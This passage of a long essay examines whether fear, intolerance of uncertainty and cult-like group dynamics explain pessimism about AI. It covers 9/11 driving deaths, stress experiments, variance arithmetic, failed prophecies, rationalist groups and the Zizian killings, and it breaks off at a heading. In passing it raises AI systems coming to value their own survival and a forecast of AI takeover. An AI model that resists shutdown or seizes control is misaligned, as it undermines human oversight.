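After September 11, many Americans drove rather than flew. Gerd Gigerenzer, a psychologist who studies how people use statistics, compared fatal crashes in the last three months of 2001 with the same months in earlier years. In *Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents* (2004), he estimated that about 350 more people than usual died on the roads, more than were killed aboard the four hijacked planes. He later extended the estimate to about 1,500 deaths over twelve months.

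Driving instead of flying was a poor way to stay safe after September 11. Michael Sivak and Michael Flannagan calculated in 2003 that attacks on that scale would have had to happen about once a month to make flying as dangerous as driving the same distance. Some travellers may have expected attacks that often, while others may have known that flying was safer but found the thought of a hijacking unbearable. The extra driving by both groups would look the same in the records.

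It is also uncertain how many of the deaths came from avoiding planes. An extra 1,500 deaths is less than 4% of the roughly 42,000 on American roads in a normal year, so a modest change in other causes could matter. Su and colleagues (2009), in *Driving Under the Influence (of Stress)*, found that the rise in deaths was concentrated in the Northeast, near the attacks. Police there also issued more citations for driving under the influence of alcohol or drugs, and the researchers suggested that stress had made people drive worse rather than more. Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer (2012) replied in *9/11, Act II* that driving had increased most near New York and in states with plenty of roads and cars, and that deaths had risen in the places where people drove more. Some people may also have driven to avoid the new queues at airport security rather than out of dread.

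In both explanations the attacks led to the deaths, but only Gigerenzer's involves people exposing themselves to one risk by fleeing another. The equivalent for AI would be a ban that people adopted out of dread, without comparing the dangers it created with those it removed.

Fear usually makes people more careful in the laboratory too. Wake, Wormwood and Satpute (2020), in *The Influence of Fear on Risk Taking*, combined 136 results from 9,544 people and found that fear and anxiety were associated with taking fewer risks. The effect was small to moderate and varied widely between studies. Anger may make people take more risks. *Revisiting the Effects of Anger on Risk Taking* (2017) describes an experiment in which angry people gambled more than frightened ones, and its own meta-analysis found that anger made men, but not women, take more risks. These findings are averages over choices,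 many of them about small sums, and someone can decline a bet without misjudging the odds.

### What frightening messages do

Campaigners often hope, and their critics worry, that fear will spur people into action. The largest test so far was *Addressing Climate Change with Behavioral Science* (Vlasceanu et al., 2024), which tried eleven kinds of message on 59,440 people in 63 countries. A gloomy account of the consequences of climate change raised people's willingness to share information on social media by 12.1%, more than any other message did.

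Participants could also help the climate through a tedious task, picking out certain numbers from pages full of them. The researchers paid for a tree for every page completed. None of the eleven messages led people to do more of this work, and several led them to do less. Reading or writing about climate change may have used up their patience. Still, sharing a frightening post takes a second and shows little about what a person would give up to prevent the disaster.

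People who expect the end of the world can still favor action. PsyPost's *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* describes research in which those who felt that the end was near judged global threats more severe and supported more extreme action against them. Because these people already held the belief, the research can't show what would happen if a message persuaded someone new.

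Neuroscience News reports three experiments by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, with 10,800 participants, that tested whether messages about AI catastrophe distract people from present harms such as biased systems. People who read about existential threats became more concerned about those threats but no less concerned about present harms, which still worried them more. This is some evidence that alarming coverage affects opinion, but the greater concern could reflect new information as easily as fear, and people can become more concerned about a threat without judging it more probable.

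A less alarming message can worry people more. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* describes an experiment in which participants read that experts expected AI to replace workers in many professions. Each group was given a different date, and only the most distant, 2060, significantly raised participants' worry about losing jobs. The researchers suggested that people found it more believable than a warning of imminent disruption.

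## Do people prefer a predictable bad outcome to an uncertain one?

Verdon explains doomers partly by their fear, but he also told Manifold that they can't live with uncertainty. He might have meant that they talk themselves into believing in doom, or that they favour policies that make the future safer but duller. Experiments on uncertain pain help to test the first idea, and simple arithmetic helps with the second.

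### Stress is highest at 50%

*Computations of uncertainty mediate acute stress responses in humans* (de Berker, Rutledge and colleagues, 2016) reports the experiment that best supports Verdon. In each of 320 rounds, 45 volunteers saw one of two rocks and guessed whether there was a snake under it. Whenever there was a snake, they received a painful shock to the hand. A correct guess earned 5p but couldn't prevent the shock. The chance of a snake under a given rock changed every 26 to 38 rounds, between 10% and 90%, so the volunteers had to keep revising their estimates. The researchers inferred those estimates from the guesses.

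The volunteers felt most stressed when they thought the chance of a shock was 50%. The researchers measured this kind of uncertainty as

p × (1 − p)

where p is the chance of a shock that the person believes in. It equals 0.25 when p is 50%, but only 0.09 when p is either 10% or 90%. The volunteers' pupils and sweating followed the same pattern.

People can therefore find a probable shock less stressful than an even chance of one. But the experiment measured stress, not preference. Someone who found the 50% rounds more stressful might still choose them over the 90% rounds to get fewer shocks.

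The formula also treats near-certain safety and near-certain harm alike. In the Forecasting Research Institute's project, the concerned group's p(doom) of 20% gives 0.16 and the sceptics' 0.12% gives about 0.001, while a p(doom) of 99.5% would give about 0.005. If the same pattern holds for extinction, the concerned group's estimate was less comfortable to hold than the sceptics'. People who couldn't bear uncertainty would tend to avoid the estimates of 10%, 20% and 50% that Ozy Brennan heard from AI safety workers. Verdon's theory fits the occasional 99% better, but it would fit an estimate of 0% just as well.

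Stress about uncertainty also didn't seem to ruin anyone's judgment. Volunteers whose reported stress followed the uncertainty more closely tended to guess better (a correlation of 0.37). Perhaps the stress helped them learn, or perhaps attentive people were both better at guessing and more aware of the odds. Volunteers with more stressful lives tended to learn as though the odds were less stable (0.39), which is almost the opposite of settling on one known future.

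### Wanting a warning

Given the choice, people and animals often prefer shocks that come with a warning. Lanzetta and Driscoll found this in people in 1966, and Badia, Culbertson and Lewis found it in animals in 1971. Seligman and Binik compared three explanations in *Safety signal hypothesis*: a warning might help an animal brace itself, it might satisfy a wish for less uncertainty, or it might be welcome because its absence means safety.

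Suppose a rat gets ten shocks an hour at random. It has no reason to relax at any point in the 3,600 seconds. If a ten-second tone comes before each shock, the rat only has to be afraid for 100 seconds and can relax for the other 3,500, even though it gets the same number of shocks.

An experiment with a two-sided box supported the safety explanation. Rats preferred a side with an all-clear signal to a side with no signals. When both sides had the all-clear, they preferred the side without a warning, so they didn't value knowing that a shock was coming. *Safety signals reinforce instrumental avoidance in humans* found that people like an all-clear too. In one experiment, participants could click on either of two new pictures, and they preferred the one that produced a signal they had learned to associate with safety.

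Believing that doom is certain may end the suspense, but it leaves a person with nothing to feel safe about. A warning tone also gives a rat real information about when shocks will come, whereas people who talk themselves into certainty have learned nothing about the future. Choosing the tone doesn't mean believing that shocks are more likely, since the rat should expect ten an hour with or without it.

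Some results are closer to what Verdon describes. In another experiment, rats spent most of their time where shocks were predictable but uncontrollable, rather than where they were controllable but unpredictable. Even there, the predictable side had clear periods of safety. *Paradoxical choice and the reinforcing value of information* describes a strong preference among animals for early news about a delayed reward, even when the news can't help them get more of it. In seven experiments reported in *Understanding Unpredictability*, Gerten found that people, too, would give up a substantial part of their possible earnings to deal with a predictable partner.

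The effect may also depend on how bad the event is. In *Anxious Responses to Predictable and Unpredictable Aversive Events*, Grillon, Baas and colleagues measured how strongly people startled while waiting for an electric shock or a milder blast of air to the throat. Unpredictability made people startle more strongly when they expected shocks, but not when they expected air. Extinction is far worse than a shock, so uncertainty about it could be very hard to bear. But an experiment with shocks can't show whether that would change anyone's estimate of the risk.

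### More pain to avoid the wait

Some people will choose a worse outcome to get it over with. Berns and colleagues (2006), in *Neurobiological substrates of dread*, gave volunteers shocks to the foot and offered them choices between different voltages and delays. Almost a third sometimes took a stronger shock rather than wait for a weaker one. The researchers could use brain scans to distinguish these "extreme dreaders" from the others even when there was no choice, because activity in areas that process pain rose at a different rate as they waited for the shock.

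In *Dread and the Disvalue of Future Pain* (2013), Story, Vlaev and colleagues found something similar with delays of up to about 15 minutes. Their 33 participants chose the larger number of shocks about a third of the time, mostly to have them sooner. Eight always took the earlier shocks, however many there were. Of the rest, 12 leaned towards earlier pain, four leaned towards later pain, and seven showed no clear preference about timing. The remaining two preferred pain soon to pain after a short delay, but were readier to accept a long delay. When the researchers described the same shocks as relief from a larger number, people were less eager to get them over with.

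These people knew they would get shocks either way, so they were avoiding the wait rather than an uncertain outcome. If people worried about AI felt the same way, they should want the catastrophe to come sooner. But they usually ask for a pause, which would make the wait longer.

### Ambiguity, uncertainty and closure

Psychologists and economists use several similar terms for discomfort with the unknown, and these terms lead to different predictions about p(doom). Imagine three patients who have found a lump that might be cancer.

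A patient has to choose between an old operation with a known 10% failure rate and a new one whose failure rate is unknown. He chooses the old one because its odds are known, a preference economists call ambiguity aversion. *Are ambiguity aversion and ambiguity intolerance identical?* (Tanaka, Fujino et al., 2015) contrasts this preference with ambiguity intolerance, a clinical psychology term for a tendency to find ambiguous situations undesirable.

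The standard example of ambiguity aversion uses two urns. One holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones, and the other holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on the first urn, whichever colour wins. They can't consistently think that both colours are less than 50% likely in the second urn, because the two chances must add up to 100%. Their choice therefore reflects a dislike of unknown odds rather than a belief that they will lose. Someone could similarly dislike the unknown odds of AI without raising their estimate of doom. They might not like a worldwide ban any better, since nobody knows the odds that it would lead to tyranny.

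A second patient knows that the chance of cancer is only 1% but can't stand it, and asks for one test after another. Psychologists call this intolerance of uncertainty. According to *Seeking certainty about Intolerance of Uncertainty*, people who are very intolerant of uncertainty find uncertain events threatening and may search for too much information, avoid the situation or act on impulse. *From Uncertainty to Anxiety* explains that some definitions emphasize finding a possible bad event unacceptable however unlikely it is, which resembles probability neglect.

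A third patient decides by the evening that the lump is harmless and stops reading about it. She has a strong need for closure, meaning a desire for definite answers. *Ambiguity and uncertainty tolerance, need for cognition, and their association with stress*, a study of Italian doctors, describes a 42-item test of this trait, with statements such as "I don't like situations that are uncertain". People who score high tend to avoid new information to reach a conclusion quickly.

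Researchers disagree about the boundaries between these traits. According to *Seeking certainty about Intolerance of Uncertainty*, research has shown that intolerance of uncertainty is distinct from the need for closure and similar traits, but *From Uncertainty to Anxiety* argues that definitions of the trait are still too broad and inconsistent to treat it as an independent factor.

Need for closure comes closest to what Verdon describes, because it makes people settle on an answer, but it doesn't determine which one. The third patient could have decided that she was dying, and someone tired of arguing about AI could conclude that it is "just a tool". A survey could test Verdon's theory by measuring need for closure alongside p(doom). If he is right, people with a high need for closure should give estimates near 100%. If they simply want an answer, their estimates should cluster near 0%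 or near 100%. Wishful thinking would shift their estimates towards 0%, just as it made Engelmann and colleagues' participants more optimistic when they faced shocks they couldn't prevent.

### The arithmetic of killing variance

If Verdon means that worried people favour safer but duller policies, the question is what those policies would cost. Suppose a technology has a 5% chance of a payoff of −100, a 90% chance of 10 and a 5% chance of 200. The average payoff is

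0.05 × (−100) + 0.9 × 10 + 0.05 × 200 = 14

The table shows what happens if a policy replaces one or both of the extreme outcomes with the ordinary payoff of 10. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean.

| Policy | Average payoff | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14 | 2,394 |
| Replace the loss | 19.5 | 1,715 |
| Replace the large gain | 4.5 | 575 |
| Replace both | 10 | 0 |

If worried people wanted to reduce variance for its own sake and could remove only one extreme outcome, they should remove the large gain. That would cut the variance by about three-quarters, while removing the loss would cut it by just over a quarter. People who want to remove only the loss are trying to prevent harm, and the lower variance is a side effect.

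The second row of the table matches Hsu's suggestion that worried people would welcome any variance except the risk of disaster. Verdon's answer, that "you can't make that trade", means that any policy that removes the loss will also remove the gain. That leaves the last row, where the average of 10 is worse than doing nothing.

Verdon compared a society without variance to a stiff structure that cracks when the forces on it change. He also cited the biologist Ronald Fisher, who showed that a population with more genetic variation in fitness can adapt faster. But natural selection works because badly adapted animals die and the rest of the population survives, which can't happen in a catastrophe that kills everyone.

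His other example was San Francisco, where investors back many risky start-ups and a few produce huge returns. This actually shows that people can sometimes cut off one tail of the range of outcomes. Under limited liability, an investor can't lose more than they put in but can gain a hundred times as much. Creditors and the public may bear some of the remaining loss, so the law partly shifts the bad tail to them.

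Hsu later gave a better argument for Verdon's position. If the greatest gains come only from superintelligent AI, and that same AI could threaten humanity, then never allowing such a threat means giving up those gains. Some AI safeguards might therefore remove benefits along with the danger, which seat belts don't do. For example, the biological knowledge that lets a model design new medicines may also be enough for it to help design a virus.

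Most policies would fall somewhere between the extremes. If a policy removes a share a of the chance of the loss and a share b of the chance of the large gain, the average payoff becomes

14 + 5.5a − 9.5b

A policy that removed the whole risk would be worthwhile if it also removed less than 58% of the chance of the gain. This threshold depends heavily on the stakes. If the loss were −1,000 instead of −100, giving up the entire chance of the gain would be worthwhile if it removed more than about 19% of the risk. If the gain were 2,000 and the loss still −100, removing the whole risk would justify giving up less than 6% of the chance of the gain.

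Verdon seems to believe that some policies can reduce the risk of disaster and keep the benefits of AI, even though he says nobody can do this. He recommends spreading AI widely so that nobody can use it to dominate everyone else, and using better AI to protect computer systems and human health against attack. He also told John Greer that some regulation of AI might be acceptable, although he thinks it is best to have none for now. So he and the people he criticises disagree more about which policies would work than about whether they like variance.

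### Can predicting doom help to cause it?

A recent paper seems to support Verdon's claim that dwelling on doom helps bring it about. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) reports four studies with 1,305 people, based on a philosophical puzzle called Newcomb's problem.

In the basic version, participants could take two boxes or only the second. The first box held $1. The second held $3 if an AI system had predicted that the person would take only that box, and nothing if it had predicted that they would take both. The AI had already made its prediction, so taking both boxes would always pay a dollar more than taking only the second. Yet 41% of people took only the second box, compared with 26% when a random wheel had filled it. In a larger study, 42 to 45% took only the second box with an AI, and about 15% did with a random generator.

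Someone might leave the dollar because they see their own choice as evidence of what the AI predicted. If the AI is right with probability q, a person who reasons this way expects $3q from the second box alone and $1 + $3(1 − q) from both. Taking one box looks better only if q is more than two-thirds. But participants in the larger study estimated the AI's accuracy at 62 to 63% on average, so most of those who gave up the dollar probably weren't following this calculation exactly.

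The AI in the first study made no real predictions, because the researchers had programmed it to give the same answer for everyone, that they would take one box. Predictions from human experts also affected people's choices. In made-up situations, such as deciding whether to go to another job interview, people gave up the extra option 27% of the time when an AI had made a prediction about them, 37% when a human expert had, and 11% when there was no prediction.

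In the last study, people played five rounds and saw the results. The AI always made the same prediction, but its overall accuracy rose from 51% to 59% because some people changed their choices. Naito and Shirado call this a self-fulfilling prophecy, but much of it has a simpler explanation. The improvement came when the AI always predicted that people would take both boxes, which meant the second box was always empty. Anyone who noticed this had a good reason to start taking the dollar.

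This is very weak evidence about forecasts of extinction. Each participant was responding to a supposed prediction about their own next choice, which they alone controlled. Whether AI destroys civilisation depends on the choices of many people who disagree about the forecast. The participants who took one box were also acting as if the AI had made the prediction they hoped for, rather than giving in to an outcome they feared.

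A predicted disaster can happen because frightened people react to the prediction in ways that cause it. If depositors expect a healthy bank to fail, they withdraw their money, and the bank may collapse. Verdon suggested this could happen with AI. He thinks current systems have little or no interest in surviving, but if that changed, people who wanted to unplug them and bomb data centres could provoke the war they feared. A government might also rush to build dangerous systems because it expected a rival to build them first.

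Warnings can also lead people to prevent the predicted harm. In the 1970s chemists warned that gases used in spray cans and refrigerators would damage the ozone layer. Governments agreed in 1987 to phase the gases out, and the layer has begun to recover.

The same warning can both reduce a danger and add to it. Suppose a catastrophe has a 10% chance of happening if nobody mentions it, and warnings lead to precautions that cut the chance to 7%. If the warnings also start a race that adds two percentage points, the chance is 9%, and the warnings have still helped. If the race adds four points, the chance is 11%, and silence would have been safer. Verdon gives examples of the harm but doesn't estimate the size of either effect.

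He doesn't follow his own advice about keeping quiet. When Hsu asked him to describe the future he feared, in which a world government controls AI, he said he almost didn't want to think about it, in case he gave anyone ideas. He then described it in detail and later called his message "a wake-up call".

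## Do groups that expect catastrophe behave like cults?

Verdon says that people in Berkeley talk one another into predicting doom and cast out anyone who changes their mind, and Andreessen calls the movement a cult. People use the word loosely. Spencer Greenberg, host of the podcast Clearer Thinking, guesses that they associate five to ten traits with cults and call a group "cult-y" once it has three or four. One trait he lists is having strong beliefs that differ from those of the surrounding society. The rationalist community, a network that grew out of Yudkowsky's essays on clear thinking, has this trait, but so did the first campaigners against slavery.

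Some kinds of behaviour are more likely to damage a group's judgment, and an outsider can look for them:

- Penalties for dissent. Members who lower their p(doom) lose friends, work or somewhere to live.
- Isolation. Members live, work and socialise only with one another, so they rarely hear from anyone who thinks they are wrong.
- Control by a leader. One person decides what the others believe or how they spend their time and money.
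- Beliefs that survive failed predictions. A deadline passes and members remain as confident as before.

### How like-minded people talk themselves further

Like-minded people tend to hold more extreme views after discussion, which psychologists call group polarization. Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni reported in 1969 that French students who mildly liked President de Gaulle and mildly disliked Americans held both attitudes more strongly after discussing them. For *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (2007), David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie gathered 63 people from two Colorado cities, liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs. Participants discussed climate change, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions in groups from their own city. The Boulder groups became more liberal on all three issues, the Colorado Springs groups became more conservative, and disagreement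 within the groups shrank.

One cause is that people mostly hear new arguments for the side they already favour. Suppose five friends each know three reasons to fear AI and one reason not to. If their reasons for fear are all different but their reason against is the same, each arrives knowing three reasons for fear and leaves knowing fifteen, still with only one against. This can happen without anyone being irrational or afraid of being thrown out, because they didn't invite anyone who knew the other reasons against. People also like to seem at least as committed as their friends, which fits Ozy Brennan's remark that someone who says 50% can feel moderate among colleagues who say 99%.

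These experiments measured attitudes, and numerical estimates may behave differently. In *The wisdom of partisan crowds* (2019), Joshua Becker, Ethan Porter and Damon Centola asked all-Republican and all-Democrat groups to estimate figures on politically charged topics. When people could see others' average answer and revise their own, they became more accurate, and the two parties' estimates moved closer together. But the participants exchanged only numbers, on questions with known answers, while people who worry about AI also exchange arguments, and nobody can look up the answers to their questions.

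### The moderates leave first

Yudkowsky warned his readers about these dangers in 2007, when the rationalist community was only beginning to form. In *Every Cause Wants to Be a Cult*, he argued that a good cause can attract a cultish following without any hidden flaw, simply because its supporters are human. He compared the process to food spoiling in a refrigerator that has lost power, because a group with an unusual goal has to keep working to stay sane.

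*Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs* compares a group after a setback to a cooling gas. A gas cools when its fastest atoms escape, because those left behind have less energy on average. After a setback, a group's most sceptical members are likely to leave first, and the rest lose the people who were restraining them.

Suppose a group has ten members whose p(doom)s are 10%, 20%, 30%, 50%, 60%, 70%, 80%, 90%, 95% and 95%, an average of 60%. If the three least worried leave, the average rises to 77%, although nobody has changed their mind. If everyone who stays then lowers their estimate by five points, the average is 72%, still higher than it was before the three left, even though each remaining member has become less worried. Nobody is left to argue for 20%. Yudkowsky concluded that groups should tolerate their dissenters, including the irritating ones.

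### The flood that never came

Yudkowsky took an example from *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), long the standard account of how believers react when a predicted apocalypse doesn't happen. Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago, believed aliens had told her that a great flood would come on 21 December 1954 and that flying saucers would rescue her followers first. The psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter joined the group with several paid observers, all posing as believers. Members removed the metal from their clothes and practised a password, "I left my hat at home".

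No saucers came. Early on the 21st, Martin wrote down a new message that the flood had been called off because the group had spread so much light. The psychologists reported that members who had avoided publicity now sought it, because winning converts eased the discomfort of having been wrong. Festinger called that discomfort cognitive dissonance.

*Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”* (Kelly, 2025) uses Festinger's newly unsealed files to argue that this account is largely false. Members had been recruiting for months. Charles Laughead, a doctor and one of Martin's closest followers, sent the prophecy to more than fifty editors and publishers in August. The psychologists wrote that apparently none had printed it, but a magazine did in September. They also treated similar events differently. When Martin spent over an hour explaining the flood to a cemetery salesman in early December, they counted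 it as part of a quiet period. When she spent an hour and a half with an air force sergeant on 18 December, after the aliens had missed a first appointment, they presented it as an example of her recruiting technique.

The researchers also helped create the belief they were studying. Martin thought Riecken was a favourite son of God. On the night the saucers failed to arrive, he mocked her first explanation and walked out. Laughead followed him and said he couldn't "afford to doubt". Riecken went back inside and announced that his doubts were gone. Martin then wrote the message that called off the flood. Another observer had invented a dream about being rescued from a flood, which Martin took as independent confirmation. According to The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*, the researchers and their observers made up a third of the group.

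The group soon broke up. Martin told a UFO magazine in 1955 that she hadn't really expected the saucers to pick her up physically, and none of the 24 volumes of her later teachings defends the prophecy. Researchers who looked for increased recruiting after other failed prophecies mostly didn't find it. In 1962, Jane Hardyck and Marcia Braden described a group of Pentecostals who spent 42 days in underground shelters waiting for a nuclear disaster. They came out still believing, but didn't try to win converts. Kelly also cites studies in which Jehovah's Witnesses recruited less after failed predictions, and a Baha'i group lost members, conviction and enthusiasm. The Baha'i group's loss of conviction counts against Yudkowsky's theory, which predicts that the most convinced members stay.

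The historian Aaron Gulyas told The Debrief that Kelly's focus on recruiting was narrow, because Martin's and the Laugheads' belief in UFOs deepened after the prophecy failed. Kelly counts only belief in the specific prophecy. But when Laughead suggested afterwards that "maybe it was our spirits that were lifted", he was saving the prophecy by changing what it meant. Little evidence still supports the claim that failure makes believers recruit harder, and failure often destroys the group. There is better evidence that people give up a prediction but keep the worldview behind it.

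Keeping the worldview can be reasonable. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that AI will ever cause a catastrophe and that, if it does, the catastrophe is equally likely to come in any of the next 20 years. After five years without one, the estimate should fall to

(0.5 × 0.75) / (0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5) ≈ 43%

Someone who still puts the chance of catastrophe at 50% has ignored the evidence, but a critic who expects them to stop worrying has exaggerated that evidence. A person who had been certain of catastrophe within five years would have no such excuse for continuing to worry.

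### Joining because you feel lost

The social psychologist Michael Hogg argues that people who are unsure who they are or how to live are drawn to groups with clear boundaries and firm rules. In *Uncertainty, entitativity, and group identification* (2007), he and his colleagues made some participants feel uncertain about themselves, and these participants identified more strongly with their group if they saw it as tightly knit. In *The solace of radicalism* (2010), Hogg, Christie Meehan and Jayne Farquharson found that Australian students normally identified more with a moderate campaign group than with a radical one, but not when they felt uncertain about themselves.

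Uncertainty about oneself is different from uncertainty about the future and from the need for closure. Someone who joins a group because they feel lost may adopt its p(doom) as they make friends there and take up its routines. But these experiments measured how people felt about a group over a short time, not whether they went to live with its members.

### Harmful groups around the rationalists

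For *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?*, published in August 2025, Brennan interviewed ten people associated with various groups around the rationalist community. Brennan counts perhaps half a dozen small groups with very strange beliefs, though some of these groups seem to have done no harm. Black Lotus, a camp at the Burning Man festival, had a domineering leader, Brent Dill. If a follower objected to his behaviour, Dill would consult several others and send whichever one agreed with him to talk to the objector.

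The problems at Leverage Research, an organisation that developed theories of psychology, had no single culprit. Its researchers lived together, dated one another and put one another through sessions meant to fix their minds. Teams kept their work secret from other teams, and some members came to believe in demons. Other rationalists disapproved of Leverage, so its members apologised for it at parties and began going to fewer of them. This was a social penalty, but it was for belonging to a distrusted group rather than for having a low p(doom).

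Most interviewees said beliefs were the main cause and isolation made things worse. Expecting AI to end the world made ordinary careers seem pointless, and people without the skills for AI research attached themselves to any project that might help. Many spent hours in tense conversations about their own psychology because they thought their depression or procrastination was keeping them from preventing extinction.

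The same belief helped Mike Blume, who was depressed, lonely and unemployed when he joined Benton House, the first rationalist group house. He got up in the morning by telling himself that the future of the universe depended on his learning to program. He now works as a programmer and donates to AI safety and global health charities. Brennan found that groups did better when they had practical tasks, such as programming or building a dome in the desert, and worse when they talked for ten hours about their members' feelings.

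Belief in enormous stakes could also do damage without AI. Dill convinced some people that he was a genius who would achieve fantastic things once he stopped being depressed, which implied that no sacrifice to cheer him up could be too large. Brennan advises readers to distrust any long, abstract argument which concludes that something is "of such overwhelming importance that nothing else matters". Dill's example suggests that the infinite-stakes framing can lead people to accept terrible treatment, which supports part of the critics' case, but it doesn't show that the framing raises their estimates of risk.

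Brennan is a rationalist, and the interviewees included former partners and the father of a child's best friend. These ties made them candid, but also meant they were not a random sample. The interviewees may also prefer to think that they acted on ideas than that someone manipulated them. Many academics who study such groups consider the beliefs less important than threats, lost sleep and isolation.

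### The Zizians

The most violent case involves a group of vegans around Jack LaSota, a transgender woman who goes by "Ziz". Outsiders call them Zizians. LaSota rejects the name and denies that she and her friends formed a cult, according to a court filing the Associated Press quoted in March 2026.

WHYY's *A year after border agent's killing, 7 Zizians fight criminal charges in 3 states* (2026) lists six deaths linked to the Zizians. Emma Borhanian, a member of the group, died in 2022 during an attack on Curtis Lind, a California landlord, and Lind was killed in January 2025. The parents of another member, Michelle Zajko, were shot dead at their Pennsylvania home in December 2022. The last two deaths came in January 2025, when a traffic stop in Vermont ended in a shootout that killed border agent David Maland and Felix Bauckholt, a member of the group.

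In February 2026 seven members were in jail awaiting trial, though Scolforo and Whittle (2026) reported later that month that one had left on bail. Prosecutors have charged two members over the attack on Lind and a third, Maximilian Snyder, with killing Lind. Teresa Youngblut has pleaded not guilty to murdering Maland and could face the death penalty. Keays (2026, *‘Substantial concerns’*) reported that Youngblut's lawyers question the accuracy of law enforcement's accounts of the shooting. The case was still at the evidence-sharing stage in late September, when the judge complained about the slow progress, according to Keays (2026, *‘If you can’t do it, I’ll do it’*).

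In June 2026 a Pennsylvania prosecutor charged Zajko with murdering her parents and said she hadn't acted alone, according to a news report quoted in *Zizian Cult Update* (2026), from the partisan blog The Other McCain. Zajko had already denied any part in their deaths. As of March, prosecutors had not charged LaSota with causing any of the six deaths. LaSota faces up to 15 years in prison on a charge of possessing guns while a fugitive, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. Her lawyer questioned in March whether she was mentally fit to stand trial. In November, Fenton (2026) reported in *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution* that she would represent herself.

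The group seems to have been very isolated. Several of Brennan's interviewees said members vanished from the internet for months before turning up in the news, and LaSota and two others were living in trucks in the Maryland woods when police arrested them. The evidence that a leader controlled the group is weaker. Authorities describe LaSota as the apparent leader, but Brennan writes that before his arrest, Snyder seems to have had little contact with LaSota beyond reading her blog.

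Brennan blames the violence mainly on an obscure version of decision theory in which people should always escalate when threatened, but admits that any account of life inside the group is speculative because it has no former members. An interviewee familiar with the group thought that enormous stakes made every action seem momentous, so a gunfight with police could feel no more unusual than an argument about the dishes. But the people killed, a landlord, a member's parents and a border agent, did not build AI.

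Other cases are more directly about AI. In November 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after an alleged threat from a man who had been associated with Stop AI, a protest group that says it is committed to nonviolence. In April 2026 police arrested a man accused of throwing a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's San Francisco home, and prosecutors said he had written about the danger AI poses to humanity. Each case involved one man rather than a secluded household, so group pressure is a less obvious explanation.

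### How unusual is this?

One of Brennan's interviewees suspected that rationalists are no more dysfunctional than other people, only "more interestingly dysfunctional". Checking this requires knowing the size of the community, which has no membership list. The United States has had roughly 6 murders a year per 100,000 people. At that rate, a community of 2,000 would commit about 0.5 murders in four years, one of 10,000 about 2.4, and one of 100,000 about 24. By comparison, four killings have been linked to the Zizians, not counting the two members who died.

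The national rate is also a generous comparison, because well-educated people commit fewer murders than average. But all four killings are linked to one small circle, so they are weak evidence of how violent everyone else is.

Far more people worry about extinction than belong to any such group. In Coleman and colleagues' survey, the median American put the chance of human extinction within about a century at 5%. If that is typical, more than 100 million American adults think the chance is at least that high.

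### Disagreement in public

Rationalists argue with one another online, so penalties for dissent are easier to look for. Brennan published a guess of about 1%, far below the guesses of AI safety workers, and still writes as a member of the community. In emails to a *New York Times* reporter in August 2025, Zack Davis, another longtime member, named several more dissenters. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes expects language models to plateau before a different kind of AI overtakes them. Jessica Taylor, who used to work at Yudkowsky's institute, wrote in 2019 that people had incentives to invent reasons for expecting powerful AI soon. Michael Vassar, who once ran the institute, has complained that Yudkowsky's reputation has grown faster than his record of correct predictions.

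Most of this disagreement is about when dangerous AI will arrive and what it will look like. Someone who doubts that it is dangerous at all may be less welcome. Even on timing, one participant in the discussion around Davis's emails said that only a few people publicly predicted a long wait, and wished that someone more prominent would join them. The same discussion included the suggestion that the movement could deserve to lose credibility for raising a false alarm if language models turn out not to be the danger, though superintelligence might still be a threat years later. This is an example of an outcome that would count against the movement, which Andreessen says its members can't give.

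People in the community also change their minds. Yudkowsky went from enthusiasm about AI to dread. Daniel Kokotajlo led the writing of *AI 2027*, a detailed forecast of how AI might take over, and later in 2025 he pushed back the date by which he expected such powerful systems. Both are well known and have secure reputations, however, and a newcomer who depends on the community for work and housing may find it harder to disagree. A survey could ask people who have lowered their p(doom) whether they lost friends or work as a result.

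### Accelerationists under the same tests

Accelerationists organise mostly online and work for many companies, so they don't look isolated. Verdon founded their best-known movement but says he wants followers to start rival versions, and there is no sign that he controls how they live.

Penalties for dissent are harder to judge. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), Andreessen named Verdon's online persona as one of the "patron saints" of techno-optimism, and listed existential risk among the ideas he called enemies. He also wrote that when people die because AI that could have saved them was slowed down, their deaths are "a form of murder". Someone who believes that has a strong reason to shun a friend who favours a pause. Nobody seems to have interviewed former accelerationists as Brennan interviewed people from rationalist groups, so there is little evidence of whether such shunning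 happens.

Failed predictions are no easier to find. Verdon's warning that central control of AI would lead to tyranny has no deadline, so it can't be proven wrong on a particular day, as Martin's was. Group polarization could affect his followers too. If five friends each know three reasons to trust AI that the others don't, and all know the same one reason to fear it, they will also leave a discussion having heard fifteen reasons for trust and one for fear.

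## How accurate are estimates of catastrophic risk?

A group can be insular and still be right about a danger, so its estimates need to be checked separately. Researchers can check them only indirectly, by measuring how much people's answers depend on the wording of a question and how well the same people have predicted other events.

### What the public says

Pollsters have asked Americans whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. The wording comes from a statement that hundreds of AI researchers and company heads signed in May 2023. Two months later, 70% of 1,001 US voters agreed with it. In 2024, only about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates agreed, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026).

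A person can agree with that sentence while thinking the chance of extinction is 1% or 50%. Agreeing also doesn't require giving anything up, which may be why extinction did so much worse when Coleman and colleagues asked Americans to rank it against other problems.

The public is more pessimistic about AI than specialists are. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in April and May 2026, 42% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters (people selected for a record of accurate forecasts in tournaments). But two-thirds of the public also expected AI to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships, so someone can be pessimistic about AI without expecting it to kill people.

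### Five per cent, or 1 in 15 million

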